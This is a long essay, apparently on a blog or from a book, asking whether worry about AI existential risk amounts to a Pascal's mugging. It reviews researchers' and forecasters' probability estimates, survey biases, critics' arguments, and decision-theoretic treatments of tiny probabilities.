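| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% | 1,000 |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | 1,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | More than 1,000 |
| Nanda, 2026 | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% | At least 1,000 |
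| Amodei | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated | 10–25% | 1,000–2,500 |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | 20% | 2,000 |
| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% | About 5,000 |
| Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 7,000 |
| Yampolskiy | "Doom", loosely defined | Not stated | 99.9% | About 10,000 |

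The superforecasters are the most useful sceptics in the table, because they had studied the question and had a good record on others. Their estimate of 0.38 percent was about an eighth of the AI experts' estimate. But it is still 3,800 times one in a million, and higher than the 0.1 percent that Yudkowsky said he is usually fine with ignoring. Someone who accepts it can't call AI risk a Pascal's mugging on the grounds that a catastrophe is too unlikely.

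LeCun's estimate of "below 0.01 percent" is the only one in the table that Buffon would have ignored. It could mean 1 in 20,000 or one in a trillion, so we can't tell whether it makes the risk Pascalian under the other cut-offs. Other sceptics don't give a number. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that predictions of doom need to be falsifiable to count as science. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, explained why a computer-designed plague would probably fail. Both objections deserve an answer, but neither implies a probability below one in a million.

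Buffon's figure was for the risk of dying within a day, whereas the superforecasters' 0.38 percent covers almost eighty years. Spread evenly over that time, their estimate comes to about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is below Buffon's cut-off. But it is still about fifty times one in a million, so the risk passes Lewis's test per year as well as over the whole period.

Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Someone might say 0.38 percent because they expect strong precautions, but would say something much higher if they expected none. A critic would be wrong to cite such a forecast as a reason to do without the precautions. Williams avoided this problem by stating the condition on which his estimate depends.

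### Who chose to answer

All of this assumes that the published numbers reflect what the relevant people think. The most obvious reason to doubt this is that about nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they compared responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how worried the people who didn't reply were.

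One can work out how bad the problem could be. Suppose that everyone who didn't answer the extinction question believes the risk is exactly zero. The 1,489 people who did answer gave a mean of 18.2 percent, so the mean for all the addresses would be

(1,489 × 18.2%) / 19,874 = 1.4 percent.

In that case the median would be zero, and the claim that a typical AI researcher sees a 10 percent risk would be false. But the average would still be 1 in 73. Even with most of the group unworried, you could get a Pascalian probability from it only if you were almost certain that the worried members were wrong.

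The researchers AI Impacts approached may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In the other direction, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from.

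In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI for years, so the difference in attendance could account for part of the gap between the groups' forecasts. It doesn't show which group is right, since people might have attended the meetups because they already found the evidence alarming.

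Self-selection can have a large effect on these estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organizers had changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

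The statements by AI company staff are the least representative. Some of them, including Irving's and Nanda's, come from video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that safety staff are overrepresented, and that Palisade had released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed, all of which Palisade admits. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

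The many estimates of 10 percent are also not independent of one another. Once a number is famous, people repeat it or judge their own view against it, as Hinton may have done. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers were asked AI Impacts' question and the typical answer was 10 percent. These aren't 241 new opinions, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of reporting on earlier surveys.

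### Percentages and odds

Question wording also changes the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of AI Impacts' extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it uses four versions of the question and gets similar answers to all of them.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which version of the question they saw. The mean was 14.4 percent when the question covered only the next hundred years and 16.2 percent when it had no deadline. Sensible answers would differ in this direction, since a catastrophe within a hundred years can't be more likely than one at any time.

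In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median estimate for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent. The median for the same disaster happening *because humans fail to control AI* was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and the medians may differ by chance. But a factor of two is small compared with the gap between either estimate and a Pascalian probability.

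The respondents were also inconsistent about the pace of progress. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about every *occupation* being fully automatable, they gave even odds by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts says the reason isn't clear.

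FRI found a much larger effect when it surveyed the general public. It asked people for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, it first showed participants the odds of ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X", and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

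The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Under Borel's cut-off, we would treat the first as a serious danger and ignore the second, although even 1 in 15 million is well above the one in a billion Tarsney suggests. If the answer scale affected AI researchers as much, their 10 percent would become about 1 in 7.5 million, and a critic could reasonably say that the high estimates come from asking for percentages. AI Impacts got similar answers to four versions of its question, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the versions vary the description of the disaster rather than the scale on which people answer.

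A percentage scale probably raises people's estimates. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1 percent because it looks like a small number. But the list of odds can lower them, since people may ask themselves whether extinction is more or less likely than a baby becoming president. The low answer also looks too low. It is slightly below the bottom of Lewis's range for a "planet killer" asteroid alone, even after allowing for the shorter period, and the participants were supposed to include every other cause of extinction too.

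An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity in a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it had probably affected the tournament less than the public survey, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is his opinion, but the superforecasters' other answers support it. They put extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons and 0.0043 percent from natural causes, so they were clearly willing to give very small percentages, and their figure for AI was almost ninety times their figure for natural causes.

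Answers in words avoid this problem, but readers can't compare an answer like "very low" with a numerical cut-off. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries about the danger from AI. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian news report, an average of 12 percent said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 percent in each country thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

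Researchers can misreport their own numbers, too. For its 2025 panel, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panelists would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which FRI reported as the probability of rapid progress. But someone could answer 23 percent whether they were nearly certain of that share or very unsure of it. FRI corrected the report after readers complained.

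### What the estimates are good for

These problems are serious enough that nobody should quote 10 percent as a measurement of the risk, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes to check it against. A more basic objection is that such estimates may have no sound basis, which would count against low estimates as much as high ones.

But critics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging are also claiming that other people's reasoning starts from a negligible probability. The estimates are good evidence on whether it does, even if all of them are wrong, because they show what probabilities people believe.

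Selection is much less of a problem here, because a survey answered only by worried people can show what worried people think, even though it is a poor guide to AI. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk and AI safety polled people who planned to attend, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, which is 250,000 times one in a million, and the mean was 34 percent. The question didn't mention AI specifically, and the respondents were leading figures in the field rather than typical supporters, but they are the group that critics have in mind.

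Most of the people who have published a number don't need to argue from tiny chances. If the true probability turned out to be one in a billion, they would have been badly wrong about AI, which is a different mistake from handing a mugger your wallet while believing the odds are one in a billion. Some supporters do argue from tiny chances, like the conference attendees Matthews met in 2015, and a survey can't show how many of the others would still want action if they came to think the risk was tiny.

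## Can a tiny probability be defended without assuming it?

A critic who could show that an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable would no longer be begging the question. The published estimates don't rule this out, since they could all be wrong. But the critic would need reasons that someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could accept, and those reasons would have to support a probability of about one in a million or less. Arguing that 10 percent is too high, or that nobody knows the probability, may not be enough.

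### One percent without an argument

The philosopher David Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is one of the most important things we can do. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he argues that longtermists rely on implausible claims that nobody has supported with enough evidence. An implausible claim should have a low prior, and if the evidence for it is thin, its probability should stay low. Longtermists often reply that the claim needs only a modest probability, such as 1 percent, because so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that 1 percent is a substantial probability and needs its own argument.

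One of his examples comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who repeats Bostrom's calculation but gives the figure of 10⁵² future people only a 0.01 percent chance of being right. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would still save an expected 10²⁸ lives. The blogger adds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far larger population would raise the total further.

Thorstad thinks such arguments lead to a "naming game". Anyone can name a future "time of carols", when everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, or a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. If high stakes and some nonzero probability were enough, we would have to plan for both. An opponent could answer by naming a benevolent Darryl, and the game would never end. Pascal's wager had the same problem with rival gods. Thorstad says the only way to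 end the game is to argue about which claims are more plausible.

He adds that, mathematically, most specific claims about the future must have tiny probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent. We can describe far more than 100 incompatible futures. Thorstad says he probably wouldn't hesitate to give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

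This is a good argument about detailed hypotheses, but "AI causes human extinction this century" isn't very detailed. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, yet the top card has a 1 in 4 chance of being a heart, because a quarter of all the orders begin with a heart. Similarly, each exact story about how AI kills everyone is extremely improbable, and so is each exact story about how it doesn't. The probability of extinction is the combined probability of all the stories that end in extinction. We can't tell from Thorstad's point about specific claims whether that total is large or small.

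Thorstad's examples are also mainly about how long the future will last and how many people will live in it. He spends most of the post on the "time of perils" hypothesis. Its strongest versions claim that existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay that low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that the probability of all these claims being true is anywhere near 1 percent, and he may well be right. But the probability of catastrophe depends only on the claim about present risk. David Mathers, who commented on the post, pointed out that longtermists do argue for that claim, so a general remark about low priors does little to rebut it.

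Thorstad finds the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk implausible and poorly supported, and he has criticized arguments for it elsewhere. Critics need to do this kind of work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) also does it, examining the links in the classic argument one at a time, from an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. A successful objection to any link lowers the estimated probability, but to make it small enough to be Pascalian, a critic has to show that some link is almost certain to fail, or that several are very unlikely to hold.

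Thorstad's warning against using the gambit repeatedly suggests how a critic could reach a tiny probability without assuming it, by multiplying the chances of several unlikely claims. If an argument depends on eight separate claims and the critic gives each a 1 percent chance, the probability that all are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even the lowest proposed cut-off. Carlsmith's argument isn't vulnerable to this, since the lowest of his six probabilities was 40 percent, but an argument that also depends on a vast future and a controversial theory of value might be.

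### Who has to argue for what

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad quotes as using the gambit, replied that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extremely implausible, such as, apparently, that humanity couldn't colonize other star systems within two thousand years. He therefore thinks Thorstad is "just stacking the deck" by treating his own priors as the default and demanding "extensive argument" from everyone who doesn't share them.

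Chappell also complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1 percent figure to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and inferred that this might undermine the case for reducing existential risk. Chappell argued that a hypothesis can matter a great deal even if it is probably false, just as people insure their houses even though most never burn down.

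Chappell is right about that, but a small probability can also mislead people if it comes from ignorance. Someone who debated the post with him imagined asking seven-year-olds whether the force of gravity weakens with the second, the twentieth or the two-hundredth power of distance. If 60 percent of the children picked the correct answer, the second, and 20 percent picked each of the others, the average would be about the forty-fifth power. The average is nonsense because the wrong answers are so much larger than the right one. People who assign a few percent to each astronomical future may be making the same mistake. However, we can dismiss the children's wrong answers only because physicists have measured gravity, and nobody has comparable measurements of what superhuman AI would do.

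Neither side's priors should count as the default. To change Thorstad's mind, Chappell has to give him reasons, and the same is true in reverse. A critic who isn't convinced that AI is dangerous doesn't have to prove that it's safe. But the Pascal's mugging charge requires more than being unconvinced. Saying that the risk is below one in a million means being more than 99.9999 percent sure that no catastrophe will happen, and that claim needs as much support as a claim that the risk is 10 percent.

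Thorstad's practice fits this standard. He says he doesn't publish a probability for the time of perils hypothesis because his arguments don't give adequate grounds for one. If he ended a paper by putting the probability at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, readers would rightly object that he hadn't shown it. So he calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive" and leaves readers to decide how improbable that makes it. A critic who goes from "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous" to "the risk is negligible" claims more than Thorstad is willing to.

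He adds that most of his academic readers are even less impressed by these ideas than he is. One journal editor rejected his paper on AI and power-seeking partly because the arguments it criticized included "silly napkin-math". Mathers wondered how far this skepticism goes. He guessed that most readers would say they had no idea how plausible the time of perils hypothesis was, beyond "definitely quite unlikely", which is a much weaker claim than one in a million. The person who made up the example about gravity guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years was more like 10⁻⁷. That is below Borel's cut-off, but he gave no calculation.

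### Estimates with no basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the estimates themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to defend a tiny probability is to count similar events in the past. Insurers know how often drivers in a city have accidents, so they can estimate the chance that a new driver will have one. But AI has never wiped out a species like ours, so people have compared that risk to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

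A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. No such theory covers technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, while the lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph. After months of debate, these estimates still differed by a factor of at least 100.

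We can't find out whose estimates of rare disasters to trust by checking forecasters' records. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent. The first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster with an excellent record could be overestimating rare disasters by orders of magnitude without anyone noticing.

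This is a strong reason not to rely on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but it is a bigger problem for a critic who wants to establish a tiny probability. Under the first of those scoring rules, each tenfold drop in the floor multiplies the number of forecasts needed by roughly 10,000. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in a million would take about 10²⁴ forecasts, so no track record could show that someone is good at telling one in a million from one in a billion.

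Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know that the risk is tiny. They think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but they add that "we just can't know for sure". They compare some AI safety arguments to Pascal's wager because those arguments give extinction an unfathomably large negative value by counting all the people who might one day live. They object to acting on a 1 percent risk to billions of living people because no method was used to arrive at the 1 percent.

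They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they conclude that anyone who wants to ban the open release of AI models has to justify the risk estimates behind the ban, while opponents don't have to justify low estimates. This is a fair demand to make of coercive laws, but it would be just as fair if the true risk were 10 percent, so it can't show that the risk is small.

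Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be so confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

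A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide what to do. Price points to the engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, who also had no large statistical trials to cite. He argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, we have to work with experts' rough and contested judgments because there is nothing better. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on rare events for similar practical purposes, including policy. These are arguments for using the estimates, and neither shows that the estimates are accurate.

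In *AI as Normal Technology*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, since the worst tenth of the possibilities can be far worse than the median. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, also support precautions such as independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They can disagree with more alarmed forecasters about where AI is heading without dismissing the danger.

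### From unfounded to tiny

Suppose someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent reads Narayanan and Kapoor and is persuaded that her number was a guess. She might become less confident in it or stop giving a number at all, but she hasn't learned that the risk is one in ten billion.

We can calculate how much evidence would take her there. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is odds of about 1 to 10 billion. Bayes' theorem says that new evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. To get from the first odds to the second, the evidence has to favor safety by a factor of

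(1/9) / 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹,

or about a billion to one. Ten independent findings could do it if each were about eight times likelier in a world where AI is safe than in one where it isn't. The discovery that she was guessing is nothing like that, because a guess can be too low as easily as too high.

10⁻¹⁰ isn't the natural starting point for someone who doesn't know the probability, though a critic may be right that she should never have started at 10 percent. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* retells the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious basis for assigning any particular probability to the next object being toothpaste, and many philosophers say that your degree of belief should be a range, such as 10 to 80 percent. Nobody would say that the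 chance of toothpaste must be negligible because the evidence is so poor.

A reasonable range of probabilities for human extinction from AI might extend much lower than the range for another tube of toothpaste, because extinction is a far more dramatic prospect. But if the range runs from one in a billion to several percent, a critic can't call the risk Pascalian by picking the lowest number.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages are misleading when the probabilities being combined are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 3 percent, and calls this a very radical claim. The essay's best single estimate is 1.6 percent, which is still 16,000 times one in a million.

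### Priors that shrink with the stakes

Some writers have suggested that a claim of enormous impact should start out with a very low probability *because* the impact is enormous. This would stop the mugger, because bigger promises would no longer help him.

Karnofsky proposed a version that he called a Bayesian adjustment. Experience tells us roughly how much good most actions do, and that is our prior. When someone gives us an estimate for a particular action, we should combine it with the prior and trust the estimate less the more error it is likely to contain. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates an action's value at X. If the estimate's typical error is as large as X itself, the adjusted value is

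X / (1 + X²).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. On these assumptions, a wild claim counts for less than a modest one. A large estimate can still matter under the formula, because good evidence makes the error smaller.

This can't supply the critic's tiny catastrophe probability, though it is an attractive way to handle an offer supported only by the offer itself. Karnofsky's prior is about how good an action is compared with other actions. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that nothing he had written implied an extremely low probability for any particular event. Suppose one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has an even chance of saving one. Comparing the expected number of lives saved might favor the first too strongly because its chance of success is an overestimate, or because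 saving one person has indirect benefits that nobody counted. Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment doesn't rule out existential risk charities in general, only those with no strong argument that they would have any effect.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the leverage penalty. If the fate of N people depends on one of them, your prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N. When the mugger says that you alone can save N people, the expected number of lives saved is therefore about N × 1/N, or 1, however large he makes N.

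### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky wrote a story to show what is wrong with assigning such a tiny prior. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim replies that the probability of being able to affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the street scream. The victim is still unmoved, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain can take in. The victim is a "Pascal's Muggle", someone who couldn't believe in the mugger's power to save so many people even if it were real.

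A few days later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute shows the victim simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could create about a googolplex people. Everyone on Earth would then be in a position to affect a googolplex lives, so the victim has to reject the equations however well they fit.

Yudkowsky thought that the penalty might work better than the story suggests, at least for stakes no bigger than the known universe. If the galaxies we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of the few people on whom all this depends is around 10⁻⁶⁸. 226 bits of evidence would overcome that prior, and our eyes take in about a megabit per second. If we take what we see at face value, looking around a room is enough to convince us that we are humans living on Earth before any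 of those galaxies have been settled.

A leverage penalty lowers the probability that a few people alive now control the fate of an enormous future population. Even a severe penalty wouldn't make an AI catastrophe improbable, because doubting that this population will ever exist gives us no reason to expect humanity to survive. Humanity dying out soon is one way the population could fail to exist.

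Defenders of such priors sometimes admit that they adopt them because the alternative leads to terrible decisions. They compare them to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which we also can't justify from experience without arguing in a circle. The comparison has some merit, because we have to start from some prior. But an opponent may suspect that the defender has decided what to do and chosen beliefs to match, much like an unsupported Moorean shift. And the defender may still be willing to consider a good reason for thinking that an action has a small but not tiny chance of an enormous effect, even if they won't act on a chance that merely can't be ruled out. Such a defender would consider Carlsmith's argument while ignoring the mugger.

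Yudkowsky also warned about a more ordinary kind of Muggle, who accepts a prior of one in a million without question and then finds a clever reason to doubt any evidence that might overturn it. Suppose this person sees four independent pieces of evidence, each 100 times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. Together they favor danger by 100⁴, or 10⁸, to 1, which raises the odds from one in a million to 100 to 1. But if the person explains away each piece as hype, self-interest or selection bias, their estimate stays at one in a million.

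Sometimes those explanations are correct. For example, surveys of people who worry about AI do overrepresent worried people. But the critic makes a mistake by checking every alarming piece of evidence for flaws and never checking the basis for the one-in-a-million estimate. A critic can guard against this by saying in advance what evidence would raise the estimate, and by how much.

### When a reassuring argument might be wrong

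Suppose the critic has a real argument that the risk is tiny, and it looks convincing. There is still some chance that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for very low estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is. A safety report gives only the first of these risks, P(X | A).

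For example, suppose an argument says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁰. We are 99 percent confident in the argument, and we think that if it is wrong, the risk is 1 percent. Then

P(X) = 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The result is a million times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. If the critic grants a 1 percent risk in that case, they would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure the argument is sound to get the total below one in a million.

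Few arguments deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on medical journals, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists also make mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

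Particle colliders provide a closer comparison. An influential study concluded that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the study's estimate of the risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case relied on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

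According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano went much further when discussing the Large Hadron Collider, speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-million risk of disaster if it was, the total risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

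The published safety analysis, which Mangano co-wrote, was more persuasive than that number because it gave several reasons. Our best theories imply that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the collider would be no more dangerous than the cosmic rays that already hit the Earth. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, similar black holes should have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. A critic of AI risk would need comparable arguments to defend a figure like 10⁻¹⁰, and none of the critics discussed so far has offered them.

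The formula also applies to people who are sure AI will kill everyone. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 99 percent, but has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is only 10 percent. The combined estimate falls to about 90 percent. At moderate probabilities, allowing for mistakes often makes little difference, as in Ord and colleagues' example of 10 percent becoming 10.001 percent. Extremely low estimates rise much more because almost any alternative is higher.

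### Why the mugger can't use the same argument

If allowing for our own fallibility raises a probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴, the mugger might try to use the same argument. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger asks Yudkowsky whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky says he couldn't. The mugger concludes that Yudkowsky should give him five dollars, but Yudkowsky refuses.

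He refuses because there are too many claims like the mugger's. If we raised the probability of each of a million incompatible stories to 10⁻⁴ because we might have misjudged it, the total would be 100, but it can't exceed 1. Yudkowsky thought a claim has to meet some condition before we worry about being overconfident in rejecting it, though he didn't say exactly what the condition was.

Karnofsky also rejected the idea that a sufficiently low probability must be a mistake. Suppose someone says they will pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰. You have to give at least one number a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, even if you suspect that the generator isn't truly random. Doing so isn't arrogant, and you can still change your mind easily. If the person reports that this number came up, you will probably believe them at once.

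Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry about their own method, that it might forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out.

AI differs from the mugger in P(X | not A), the risk that remains if the reassuring argument fails. If your reason for doubting the mugger's magic powers is mistaken, he almost certainly still doesn't have any. Thorstad could fairly ask why AI should be different, and call the 1 percent in the example above another nontrivial probability gambit, but for AI an argument supports the number. If Doctorow is wrong and people do build AI of the kind Carlsmith describes by 2070, Carlsmith's other five steps imply a risk of about 8 percent.

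A critic can also challenge those steps. With the lower figures already considered for steps 3 and 5, the risk if Doctorow is wrong is about 0.25 percent. A 1 percent chance that he is wrong would then leave a total risk of about 1 in 40,000, which is still 25 times one in a million. A good enough argument about the limits of AI could justify much more than 99 percent confidence that he is right, but it would have to be far more detailed than his remark about current techniques.

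## If catastrophe is likely, can another probability in the argument be tiny?

A critic can grant that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, or even 50 percent, and still call concern about it a Pascal's mugging. She can argue that you have almost no chance of doing anything about it, or that your reasons for trying depend on a vast future population that will probably never exist. You can't answer either objection by citing surveys of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

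### God's coin

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley told a story to show that a high risk doesn't rule out a Pascal's mugging. At the end of time God will flip a coin, and everybody will go to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do this at "1 in a bajillion", but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

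To see what is wrong with his reply, let a bajillion be 10¹⁸. Your wallet makes a difference only if the coin would have landed tails and the stranger really can fix it. The difference probability is therefore

0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

If hell were certain, the overall probability would only double, from 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸. The 50 percent risk of hell is real, but almost all of the improbability comes from the stranger.

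One reader said he might hand over his wallet anyway, because in a world with such a coin he would no longer trust anything he believed. But he granted that the stranger's offer is still a mugging if you replace God with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

Thornley concluded that people who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that p(doom) is high are talking about the wrong probability. The relevant one is the chance that you personally avert a catastrophe, and he thinks the charge is wrong because that chance isn't so small. In his view, the outcome is still far from settled, and he reckons that you are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who will decide it.

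This is a good reason to reject 1 in a bajillion, but it leaves an enormous range of possible probabilities. If each person in a chain of four has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, your message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the president. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, your message has a 1 in 100 million chance. The president must then prevent a catastrophe by doing something they wouldn't have done without your message.

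### A team of five

Wiblin had offered some numbers with his 2015 complaint about the phrase "Pascal's mugging". He imagined someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of creating a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30 percent chance of solving the safety problem if people work on it harder and earlier. Five suitable researchers who start now, and continue for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by 1 percent of that 30 percent. The team's difference probability is

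10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03%,

or about 1 in 3,300. An equal share for each researcher is 0.006 percent, or about 1 in 17,000.

These chances are small, but taking them seriously doesn't require an astronomical payoff. If failure would kill the eight billion people now alive, each researcher would save 480,000 lives in expectation.

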